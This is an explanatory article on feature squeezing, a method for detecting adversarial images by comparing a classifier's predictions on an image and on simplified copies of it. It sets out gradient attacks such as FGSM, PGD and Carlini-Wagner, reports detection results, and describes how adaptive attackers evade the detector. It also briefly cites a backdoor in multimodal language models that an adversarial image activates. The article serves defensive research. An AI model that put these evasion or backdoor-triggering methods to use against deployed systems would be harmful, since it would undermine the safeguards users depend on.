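# Feature squeezing and the detection of adversarial inputs by prediction inconsistency

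## Adversarial examples and the task of detecting them

Feature squeezing is a method for detecting inputs altered to mislead a machine-learning classifier. Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi, computer scientists at the University of Virginia, introduced it in 2017 and tested it on image classifiers. The method runs a classifier on an image and on simplified copies of it, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Their paper, *Feature Squeezing*, presents the method as easy to add to any existing classifier, since it leaves the classifier unchanged. It did well against the attacks of the time, but other researchers soon built attacks that evaded it.

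### Classifiers and their errors

An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs a probability for each possible class. In a neural network, the last layer before the output computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier labels the image with the class that has the largest probability. Feature squeezing uses the whole vector of probabilities because two images can receive the same label with very different confidence.

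An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) also require that the input still resemble a valid one to a human. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by changing each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

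Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an input can fool a neural network because the network behaves almost linearly. A linear unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker raises each pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, the sum grows by ε times the average size of the weights times the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, weights averaging 0.05 in size and an ε of 0.1, the sum grows by about 3.9, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range. For the same ε and average weight size, the sum grows more when the image has more pixels.

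An attack is targeted if it succeeds only when the classifier gives the altered image a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. In both cases, the attacker starts from an image the classifier labels correctly and must keep the altered version within some distance of it. This limit stands in for human judgement, which Xu and colleagues observe is hard to model or test.

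### Measuring the change

Researchers measure the size of the change, called the distortion, with three norms. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity is the largest difference at any single pixel.

Suppose an attacker alters a four-pixel image, with values between 0 and 1, by raising one pixel by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.3. The L0 distortion is 2, the L2 distortion is √(0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.32, and the L-infinity distortion is 0.3. A second attacker raises all four pixels by 0.1, which gives an L0 of 4, an L2 of 0.2 and an L-infinity of 0.1. The first attacker's change is therefore smaller by L0 but larger by the other two norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such metric perfectly measures what people see as similar, and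 they decline to say which is best.

Distortion figures also mean little without the images they refer to. Xu and colleagues worked with three standard collections:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.
- ImageNet, in the version they used, holds 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes.

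Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and people can easily read the digits when pixels change by a quarter of their range. Classifiers for colour photographs fail at far smaller changes. One of the iterative attacks that Xu and colleagues ran changed MNIST pixels by up to 0.3 and CIFAR-10 pixels by up to 0.008, about two steps on the usual 256-level scale.

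### The attacks that recur

Most of these attacks depend on a gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's loss (its measure of error) changes as each pixel changes. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient by backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, takes a single step. It moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

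x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and J the loss for the correct class y. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced the one step with many small ones, clipping the image after each so that no pixel differed from its original value by more than ε. This is the basic iterative method (BIM), which some papers call I-FGSM. The form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* is the same procedure started from a random point within the permitted range, and an attacker can restart it many times. They ran it from 100,000 random points around single images, and the final losses were so close that they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones.

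DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), is an untargeted attack that searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. It treats the classifier as if flat planes separated the classes, steps towards the nearest plane, and repeats from the new position until the label changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, is a targeted attack that keeps L0 small. It ranks pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's score and lower the others, alters the highest-ranked ones, and continues until the target label appears or it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels.

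Carlini and Wagner built three targeted attacks, one for each norm, and most of the dispute about feature squeezing involves these attacks or descendants of them. The L2 version searches for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original. The second is a penalty for failing to reach the target class, and the constant c sets how much distortion the search will accept in order to reduce that penalty. If c is too small the attack rarely succeeds. If it is too large, the search heads for the target class with little regard for distance and ends up with more distortion than it needed, so Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works. Let b be the logit of the target class and a the largest logit among the other classes. The penalty is then

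f(x′) = max(a − b, −κ)

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed all the others before the penalty stops falling. Greater confidence requires greater distortion. At κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the others. At κ = 10, it keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 10, which, after softmax, makes the target class about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

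The L0 and L-infinity versions adapt this search. The L0 version runs the L2 search repeatedly and each time freezes the pixels that contribute least. The L-infinity version penalises only changes above a threshold, then lowers the threshold until it finds no further solution. In Xu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the L-infinity version took about 50 seconds per image, compared with 0.002 seconds for FGSM, but it fooled their classifier on every image, while FGSM fooled it on only 46%.

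### Correcting an input or rejecting it

A defence can try to label an altered image correctly, or it can refuse to label it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) divides the field this way. Adversarial training takes the first approach. The defender adds adversarial examples with their true labels to the training set, hoping that the classifier will then label new ones correctly. Detection is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require finding the right label. But a detector also rejects some legitimate inputs, which somebody then has to handle.

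A defender can use the model's label for the squeezed input, or compare its predictions on the original and squeezed inputs and reject the input when they disagree. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tried both in a short follow-up paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, and recommended detection because relying on the squeezed input alone might give attackers new opportunities. Their main paper also gives practical reasons for detection. An autonomous drone that detects an attack can return to its base, and the operator of an online classifier can identify and exclude a client who keeps submitting suspicious inputs, even if none of them has yet succeeded.

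### Scoring a detector

The detectors in this literature assign each input a score and reject inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs they reject, and the detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples they reject. Xu and colleagues count failed attempts separately because an altered image does no harm if the classifier still labels it correctly, although an operator may well want to know about such attempts.

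Lowering the detection threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second over all thresholds. The area under the curve, or ROC-AUC, measures how well the scores separate adversarial examples from legitimate inputs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input. A perfect detector has an ROC-AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

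The follow-up note supplies a worked case. With one squeezer, a median filter that smooths each pixel over a 2-by-2 window, Xu and colleagues obtained these figures against the three Carlini-Wagner attacks:

| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.33% | 1.73% | 98.80% | 0.9950 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.27% | 20.27% | 87.50% | 0.8711 |

The accuracy column makes the CIFAR-10 detector look better than it is, because half of the test images were adversarial. If only 100 in every 100,000 images were adversarial, a detector with the same detection and false positive rates would catch about 95 of them and reject some 20,000 legitimate images. Xu and colleagues attributed the high false positive rate to a mediocre classifier, which labelled only 78.3% of the legitimate images correctly and gave unstable predictions on many of them. In the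 main paper they used a better classifier and, instead of choosing the threshold for accuracy, set it so that no more than 5% of the legitimate training images exceeded it.

### Static and adaptive attackers

A detection rate applies only to the kind of attacker it was measured against. He et al. distinguish two kinds, both of whom know the classifier's architecture and weights. A static attacker targets the classifier and does not take the detector into account. An adaptive attacker also knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it too. Because the adaptive attacker needs both a wrong label and a detection score below the threshold, the relevant measure is the joint success rate, the share of inputs that the attacker gets both misclassified and accepted.

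Defensive distillation had recently given reason for caution about static tests, which use attacks not adapted to the defence. This method retrains a network on its own softened predictions, and it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks against this defence and succeeded on every image they tried. Xu, Evans and Qi, who proposed feature squeezing, knew this history. Their note of May 2017 says it does not consider an adversary who adapts to the defence, and adds that such adaptation "appears to be non-trivial".

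### Three families of detectors

Xu and colleagues sort earlier detectors into three groups. The first uses sample statistics to test whether an input resembles legitimate data, for instance by measuring how far the network's internal representation of it lies from those of known legitimate images. The second trains a detector on both legitimate and adversarial examples, either as a separate branch attached to the network or as an additional "adversarial" class in its output. The third relies on prediction inconsistency, measuring how much several predictions for the same input disagree. Feature squeezing belongs to this third group. The group also includes a method that randomly switches off parts of the network and compares the resulting predictions, and MagNet, which compares the predictions on an image before and after a trained neural network filters it.

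"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" argues that statistical methods detect adversarial examples poorly, and that trained detectors need many adversarial examples and tend to overfit to the attacks that produced them. The paper proposes a competing method, so these judgments may be biased, though the point about training data is hard to dispute. Feature squeezing needs no adversarial examples to set its threshold, and its filters, unlike MagNet's, are fixed operations that require no training. It does need more computation at inference, because the classifier has to run several times on every input.

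Methods in the third family rely on the assumption that an adversarial example which fools one predictor will fail to fool another. Earlier work gave reason to question this. Goodfellow and colleagues had stressed that networks with different architectures and different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. Feature squeezing relies on rounding or smoothing pixel values to undo adversarial changes that often survived printing and photographing. Xu and colleagues reasoned that this should work against the Carlini-Wagner attacks in particular, because these attacks change the image as little as possible and so leave little for a squeezer to remove. The same reasoning implies that an attacker willing to change the image more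 might do better.

### The order of events

The detector changed while others were attacking it, so readers need the dates to tell which version a result concerns. Xu, Evans and Qi posted the first version of their paper in April 2017 and the note on the Carlini-Wagner attacks in May. In June, He and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Nicholas Carlini, published an adaptive attack on that early design. Xu and his co-authors revised the detector, tested it against the new attack and added a reply. The revised paper, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2018), appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2018. In March, Sharma and Chen (2018) attacked the revised detector in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, using existing methods at higher settings of κ and ε without optimising against the squeezers.

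## How squeezing changes an image and a prediction

A squeezer is a fixed operation, such as rounding pixel values or median smoothing, that removes detail from an input. Its output has the same dimensions and 0-to-1 scale as the original, so the unmodified classifier can process it. Xu and colleagues require a squeezer to reverse the effect of the attacker's changes in an adversarial example and to leave the classifier's prediction on a legitimate input nearly unchanged. These requirements conflict because a squeezer that removes more of the attacker's changes usually removes more of the picture too.

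Xu and colleagues checked both by measuring how often the classifier labels squeezed images correctly. This test is slightly stricter than detection requires. If an attack changes the predicted label of a cat image from "cat" to "truck" and squeezing changes it to "ship", the label is still wrong, but the two predictions disagree, so the detector can reject the image.

### Rounding pixel values

An ordinary greyscale file gives each pixel 8 bits, which allows 256 shades. A colour file gives each pixel 24 bits, 8 for each of red, green and blue. Bit-depth reduction keeps fewer shades. To reduce a pixel value x to i bits, Xu and colleagues compute

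round(x · (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

At 3 bits, 2^i − 1 is 7, so only eight values remain: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. A pixel at 0.60 becomes 4.2 after the multiplication, rounds to 4, and comes out as 4/7, or 0.571. A pixel at 0.63 becomes 4.41 and also comes out as 0.571, so rounding erases an attacker's change from 0.60 to 0.63. But a pixel at 0.65 becomes 4.55, rounds to 5 and comes out as 0.714, so rounding turns a rise of 0.05 into one of 0.143, nearly three times as large. The cutoff between these two levels is 4.5/7, or about 0.643, and even a tiny change that crosses it moves the pixel by a full level.

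The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns that a badly built squeezer may enlarge the attacker's perturbation, and *Feature Distillation* (2018) shows mathematically that the rounding step in JPEG compression can do the same. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) measures this effect on the values inside a network. Rounding those values brought clean and attacked versions closer together when the attack was weak, but pushed them further apart when its strength exceeded 3 on a range from 1 to 8.

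Suppose pixel values are spread evenly across the range and an attacker raises every pixel by 0.008, the limit in one of the CIFAR-10 attacks. At 4 bits, neighbouring levels are 0.067 apart, so about 12% of the pixels cross a cutoff and change by 0.067, while the other 88% round to the same level as they would have without the attack. The average change is 0.12 × 0.067, which is still 0.008. Rounding therefore concentrates the attacker's change in about an eighth of the pixels without reducing its average size. It also shifts every pixel, altered or not, by up to half the gap between levels. One plausible explanation for rounding's success is that this disturbance pushes an image back across the class boundary if the attack carried it only just past. An image far inside the wrong class would be harder to push back.

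Xu and colleagues offer a different intuition, that squeezing shrinks the space an attacker can search. A 1-bit greyscale pixel has 2 possible values instead of 256, and a colour pixel with 1 bit per channel has 8 instead of about 16.8 million. But a 1-bit MNIST image can still take 2^784 forms, so the smaller number of possible images cannot explain much by itself.

Rounding works far better on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to black or close to white. The 1-bit filter has a single cutoff at 0.5, so a change of 0.3 cannot flip a pixel that began below 0.2 or above 0.8. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, estimated that in the median MNIST image an attacker can push only about 47 of the 784 pixels across the cutoff. They found no such clusters among the colours of CIFAR-10. If the levels are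 many and closely spaced, an attacker can easily move pixels from one to the next, and if they are few and widely spaced, the classifier loses detail it needs. This loss of detail reduced accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 95.01% without rounding to 94.40% at 5 bits, 92.71% at 4 bits, 83.66% at 3 bits and 38.30% at 1 bit.

The same trade-off appears in current models. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, against a PGD attack that changed pixel values by at most 3 steps on the 256-level scale. The attack cut classification accuracy from 94.89% to zero. Rounding to three levels per channel raised accuracy under attack to 80.08% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 85.85%. With two levels, the figures were 59.50% and 61.86%. They also tried Floyd-Steinberg dithering, which rounds each pixel and passes the rounding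 error to neighbours it has not yet processed. Three levels then gave 87.81% under attack and 91.74% on clean images. Twenty levels fully preserved clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack fell to 7.86%.

Rounding an image to one fewer bit can be enough to stop an attack. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an adversarial image activates a backdoor hidden in a model that handles both pictures and text. When the attacker had not allowed for the rounding, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time after rounding to 6 bits, 82.0% at 5 bits and never at 4.

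### Smoothing

A median filter slides a window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Take a 3-by-3 window with these values:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The median is 0.44, so the filter leaves the centre pixel unchanged. If an attacker turns that pixel white, with a value of 1, the nine values in order are 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48 and 1. The filter replaces the white pixel with the fifth value, 0.45, which reduces the change from 0.56 to 0.01. A mean filter would have left a change of about 0.06 at every pixel whose window contains the white pixel.

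If the attacker turns five of the nine pixels white, the median becomes 1 and the filter outputs white, even if the attacker left the centre pixel unchanged. A 3-by-3 median filter can therefore tolerate four extreme changes in a window, but not five in the same direction.

Xu and colleagues mostly used a smaller 2-by-2 window, centred on its lower-right pixel. The window's four values have two middle ones, and the filter takes the larger. It therefore resists dark pixels better than bright ones, because two white pixels are enough to make the output white but it takes three black pixels to make it black. At the borders, the filter mirrors the image to fill the missing part of the window.

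Non-local means, the third squeezer, replaces each small patch of the image with a weighted average of similar patches, which it searches for beyond the neighbouring pixels. Closer matches get more weight. The averaging removes unwanted changes if they sum to zero over the matching patches, and it preserves an edge that all the patches share. Xu and colleagues write the settings as three numbers, such as "11-3-4". With these settings, the filter searches an 11-by-11 area for 3-by-3 patches and has a strength of 4, which determines how much weight less similar patches receive. They did not use this filter on MNIST, where a patch of a handwritten digit has few good matches.

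### Matching the squeezer to the attack

An attack limited by L-infinity or L2 distortion usually makes small changes to many pixels. An L0 attack may change only a few pixels but can change each by any amount. He and colleagues describe rounding and smoothing as complementary because rounding removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. A black pixel that has become white stays white at any bit depth, but a median filter turns it black again if its neighbours are still black.

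Xu and colleagues tested this with eleven attacks by static attackers. From each dataset they took the first 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. They ran each targeted attack twice, once towards the next class in the numbering and once towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) columns are for the next-class target, and the "all attacks" column gives the average over every attack they ran on that dataset, ten on MNIST, eleven on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet.

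| Dataset | Squeezer | BIM | CW L-infinity | CW L2 | CW L0 | All attacks | Legitimate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.00 | 99.43 |
| MNIST | 1-bit | 87 | 100 | 83 | 0 | 62.70 | 99.33 |
| MNIST | Median 2×2 | 16 | 70 | 51 | 39 | 48.10 | 99.28 |
| MNIST | Median 3×3 | 14 | 43 | 51 | 67 | 55.30 | 98.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 94.84 |
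| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit | 13 | 12 | 40 | 0 | 20.55 | 94.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 29 | 69 | 84 | 7 | 44.82 | 93.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median 2×2 | 56 | 84 | 87 | 88 | 77.27 | 89.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-local 11-3-4 | 46 | 80 | 84 | 11 | 53.00 | 91.18 |
| ImageNet | None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.78 | 69.70 |
| ImageNet | 4-bit | 4 | 66 | 84 | 38 | 52.11 | 68.00 |
| ImageNet | Median 2×2 | 28 | 75 | 81 | 85 | 68.11 | 65.40 |
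| ImageNet | Non-local 11-3-4 | 25 | 77 | 87 | 43 | 57.11 | 65.40 |

With 100 images per attack, one percentage point in an attack column is a single image, so gaps of a few points may be chance. The main contrast on MNIST is far larger. The 1-bit filter restored the correct label on every Carlini-Wagner L-infinity example and on none of the L0 examples. The L0 examples differed from the originals in about 5% of the pixels, but the largest change averaged 0.996, practically from black to white. Against JSMA, the other L0 attack, accuracy with the filter was 50% and 49% for the two targets. Much of that accuracy was there without the filter, at 27% and 40%, because JSMA had often failed to fool the model.

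On the photographs in CIFAR-10, rounding still does badly against L0 attacks, but the 2-by-2 median filter does well against nearly all attacks, including those that rounding is supposed to suit. The filter raised accuracy over all attacks from 2.27% to 77.27%. On legitimate images it lowered accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%, more than doubling the classifier's error rate, because merging neighbouring pixels loses a lot of detail in a picture only 32 pixels wide. The drop in accuracy also matters for a detector, since a legitimate image whose prediction changes under squeezing may cause a false alarm.

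Non-local means reduced accuracy on legitimate CIFAR-10 images less, to 91.18%, but it restored the correct prediction for only 11% of the Carlini-Wagner L0 examples. This may be because a patch with one very wrong pixel has no close matches elsewhere in the image, so the filter's average gives most of the weight to the patch itself and the wrong pixel remains.

Xu and colleagues suspect that their squeezers work poorly against the two simpler attacks, FGSM and BIM, because these change images more than the Carlini-Wagner attacks do. Their distortion figures for CIFAR-10 support this explanation for FGSM but not for BIM. The BIM examples had an average L-infinity distortion of 0.008 and an average L2 distortion of 0.368. The Carlini-Wagner L-infinity examples for the next-class target had larger distortions, 0.012 and 0.446, yet 4-bit rounding restored 69% of them and only 29% of the BIM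 examples. Something other than the size of the change must matter, perhaps how far into the wrong class the attack moves the image.

Two papers by Xu and colleagues also suggest that median filtering corrects fewer adversarial examples when the attack is stronger. In their May 2017 note, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST with almost all settings at their defaults. With a 2-by-2 median filter, the classifier correctly labelled 93.6% of the L-infinity examples, 87.9% of the L2 examples and 75.8% of the L0 examples. For the later paper, they adjusted the attacks to produce high-confidence examples, and the corresponding figures with the same filter and choice of target were 70%, 51% and 39%. The difference in sample size, 1,000 images against 100, can hardly explain gaps this large. The most likely cause is the stronger attack setting, although the attacker still knew nothing about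 the filter.

### Adding adversarial training

A defender can combine a squeezer with a method that alters the classifier, such as adversarial training. Xu and colleagues put the 1-bit filter in front of two adversarially trained networks and ran them on all 10,000 MNIST test images. One network had trained on FGSM examples and the other on PGD examples, both with changes of up to 0.3.

Against FGSM at strength 0.3, an ordinary network with the filter in front of it reached 93.03% accuracy, slightly more than the 92.38% of a network trained on FGSM. PGD training beat the filter at strengths 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.4, which was beyond the range used in PGD training, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 14.84%, while the filter alone kept accuracy at 87.60%. Combining the filter with PGD training raised it to 94.21%.

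The filter's arithmetic explains much of this. At strength 0.4, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, and the 1-bit filter restores both. Only pixels that started between 0.1 and 0.9 can flip, and MNIST has few of them. The trained network then has to withstand a handful of flipped pixels instead of a change across the whole image. But these attacks were not designed to get past the filter, so most of their permitted distortion went into changes that rounding would erase. An attacker who knew of the filter would concentrate on the pixels that can flip.

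Chen and colleagues tested the combination of PGD training and rounding against an attacker who accounts for the rounding. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so their attack substituted a usable one, called a surrogate gradient. On MNIST at strength 0.3, accuracy was 75.39% for an ordinary network with two-level rounding, 92.72% for a PGD-trained network without rounding, and 97.32% for the PGD-trained network with rounding. The combination therefore helps on MNIST, at least against this attack. For changes of at most 0.1, they could also check every rounded image that an attacker could produce from most digits. The classifier labelled all of them correctly for 96.43% of the test images, so no attack within that limit can succeed on those digits.

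On CIFAR-10 the combination added very little. The trained network scored 45.50% without rounding, 46.80% at 3 bits and 47.11% at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the levels to fit the colours in the dataset. Rounding to 300 such colours raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 4.20% to 7.60%.

### Why a squeezer alone is not enough

Later results support Xu and colleagues' advice against relying on the squeezed image alone. He and colleagues evaded every squeezer they tested when it was used alone. *DRIFT* (2025) reports accuracy close to zero for JPEG compression and similar transformations under attacks that account for them. Belousov and colleagues are more optimistic. When their attacker took dithering into account, accuracy with three levels and an added blur fell only from 79.55% to 77.33%. But there is reason to doubt that attack, because when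 it applied the rounding at every step, it nearly stopped working even against the undefended model, whose accuracy rose from 0.39% to 91.61%. Its failure against the defended model therefore gives little information about the defence.

Xu and colleagues give an example that needs no optimisation. Suppose a system applies the 1-bit filter to every image and classifies only the result. An attacker takes a picture of a white 7 on a black background and sets the white pixels to 0.51 and the black pixels to 0.49. A person sees a uniform grey square. The filter rounds 0.51 to 1 and 0.49 to 0, so the classifier receives a crisp 7. The attacker can produce any black-and-white picture this way. Rounding enlarges a difference of 0.02 to the full range from black to white, just as it enlarged 0.05 to 0.143 at 3 bits.

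Comparing predictions guards against this attack. The detector also runs the classifier on the unsqueezed grey square, and that prediction is unlikely to match the confident 7 for the filtered image. To evade detection, the attacker would have to make the classifier output nearly the same probabilities for both images.

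## The inconsistency score and the joint detector

To compare two predictions, a detector needs a measure of how far apart they are and a limit on how far apart they may be. Xu and colleagues measure the distance by adding up the changes in probability over all classes. If g(x) is the classifier's vector of probabilities for an image x, and s(x) is the squeezed copy, the inconsistency score is the L1 distance

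‖g(x) − g(s(x))‖₁ = Σ |gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(s(x))|

The score is 0 when the two predictions are identical. It reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier puts all its probability on one class before squeezing and all of it on another class afterwards. Xu and colleagues chose L1 as a natural measure and found that it worked well. They left the comparison with other distances, including L2, to later research.

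### From predictions to a decision

The joint detector for CIFAR-10 uses three squeezers: rounding to 5 bits, a 2-by-2 median filter, and non-local means with the settings 13-3-2. It handles each image in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and store the probabilities.
2. Make three squeezed copies of the original, one with each squeezer, and run the classifier on each copy.
3. Compute the inconsistency score between the original and each copy, and keep the largest of the three.
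4. Reject the image if this largest score exceeds 1.1402. Otherwise, output the label for the original image.

If the three scores are 0.05, 1.30 and 0.20, the detector uses the maximum, 1.30, and rejects the image. It would have accepted the image if it had used the average, 0.52. Xu and colleagues chose the maximum because they expected different squeezers to undo different attacks, and an operator doesn't know in advance which attack an adversary will use. But the detector also rejects a legitimate image if just one squeezer damages it badly enough.

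In the simplest case, with two classes, the first class has probability p before squeezing and q afterwards, so the second goes from 1 − p to 1 − q. Both change by |p − q|, so the score is 2|p − q|. If an attack gives the wrong class a probability of 0.75 and squeezing lowers it to 0.25, the label flips back to the correct one. But the score is only 1.0, below the CIFAR-10 detector's threshold of 1.1402, so the detector accepts the image and outputs the attacker's label. Squeezing must change the probability by more than 0.57 to exceed the threshold.

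The threshold for MNIST is 0.0029, so a change of 0.0015 in the probability of one digit is enough for the detector to reject an image. If squeezing lowers that probability from 0.999 to 0.997, the score is 0.004 and the image is rejected, even though the classifier predicts the same digit with near certainty both times. Most legitimate digits pass because squeezing hardly changes their predictions.

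With more than two classes, the score is twice the total probability that moves between classes. It can therefore be large when the label stays the same and small when the label changes.

### Where the threshold comes from

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only legitimate training images, so that no more than 5% of them score above it. The training half has about 550 legitimate CIFAR-10 images, so the threshold for CIFAR-10 is near the 28th-highest score. In their note of May 2017, they chose the threshold for accuracy instead, which gave 0.1147 on MNIST and 0.7423 on CIFAR-10. They changed the rule because a balanced test doesn't reflect real use, where most inputs are legitimate.

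The new rule makes the threshold depend on how much squeezing disturbs legitimate images. For single squeezers on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report:

| Squeezer | Accuracy on legitimate images | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit | 94.55% | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
| 4-bit | 93.11% | 0.7930 | 44.6% |
| Non-local 11-3-4 | 91.18% | 0.7537 | 55.1% |
| Median 2×2 | 89.29% | 1.1296 | 83.6% |

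The 2-by-2 median filter lowers accuracy on legitimate images by 5.55 percentage points, so it must change the labels of at least that share from correct to wrong. The detector may reject only 5% of legitimate images, so its threshold must be high enough to accept some whose labels change, and these often have large scores. On MNIST, the same filter lowers accuracy by only 0.15 points, and its threshold is 0.0029.

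The median filter has the highest threshold and the highest detection rate in the table, because it undoes so many attacks that most adversarial examples score higher than the legitimate images it disturbs. Stronger squeezing eventually stops helping. A 3-by-3 median filter has a threshold of 1.9431 and detects 48.6%, while rounding to 1 bit has a threshold of 1.9997, almost the maximum score, and detects 1.3%.

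Taking the maximum raises the threshold further, because the largest of several scores is never smaller than any one of them. At the same false positive rate, a joint detector therefore needs a threshold at least as high as that of each squeezer in it. A detector that used only 5-bit rounding would flag an adversarial example that scores 0.9 under that squeezer, but the joint detector accepts it unless one of the other two scores exceeds 1.1402.

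On CIFAR-10, the joint detector caught 84.5% of successful adversarial examples, only five more images than the median filter alone, which caught 83.6%. The gain was larger on ImageNet, from 81.6% to 85.9%, and on MNIST, from 90.3% with 1-bit rounding alone to 98.2%. Xu and colleagues expected a separate threshold for each squeezer to work better, but they didn't test this.

### The original detection results

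For each attack, Xu and colleagues used the adversarial images they had already made from 100 seed images. They added an equal number of legitimate images, which gave 2,000 images for MNIST, 2,200 for CIFAR-10 and 1,800 for ImageNet. They split each collection randomly in half, set the threshold on one half and tested the detector on the other.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | ROC-AUC |
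|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, median 2×2 | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 0.9944 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, median 2×2, non-local 13-3-2 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 0.9574 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit, median 2×2, non-local 11-3-4 | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 0.9424 |

These are good results for a method that leaves the classifier unchanged, at least against static attackers. But Xu and colleagues used adversarial examples to choose the squeezers, though not to set the threshold. They tried several combinations and reported the one with the best detection rates across these attacks, so the detector may do somewhat worse against other attacks.

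The samples are also small. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 459 of 543 successful adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 27 of 548 legitimate images. If the images were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 81% to 87% for the detection rate and 3.4% to 7.1% for the false positive rate. The detection rate is more uncertain than that, because all eleven attacks started from the same 100 photographs. This is enough data to show that the detector catches most of these attacks, but small differences between configurations may be due to chance.

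On ImageNet, the false positive rate was 8.33%, above the 5% target. Part of the excess may be chance, since only about 22 training images lay above the threshold and only about 450 legitimate images remained for the test. Lower false positive rates are even harder to measure. A busy service might want to reject at most one legitimate image in a thousand, which works out to about half an image in a test with 548 legitimate images.

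With 100 adversarial images in every 100,000, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch about 85 of them and reject some 4,900 legitimate images.

The detector also flagged 20.00% of the failed attempts on MNIST, 22.22% on CIFAR-10 and 25.00% on ImageNet. The attacks rarely failed on CIFAR-10, so its figure is based on only 9 images, 2 of which were flagged.

### What the averages hide

The 84.53% detection rate on CIFAR-10 combines results that vary widely by attack. The joint detector caught 20.8% of the successful FGSM examples (10 of 48) and 55.0% of the successful BIM examples (22 of 40), but 93.8% of those from the other nine attacks. FGSM and BIM made up 16% of the successful examples but two thirds of the misses. On ImageNet, the joint detector caught 43.4% of the FGSM examples and 64.4% of the BIM examples.

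The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with so few images. The 95% interval for the FGSM detection rate on CIFAR-10 is about 12% to 34%, far below the rate for the other attacks. FGSM also takes far less computation than the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack, which the detector caught almost every time. The overall figure gives each attack roughly equal weight, but real attackers have no reason to use them equally often.

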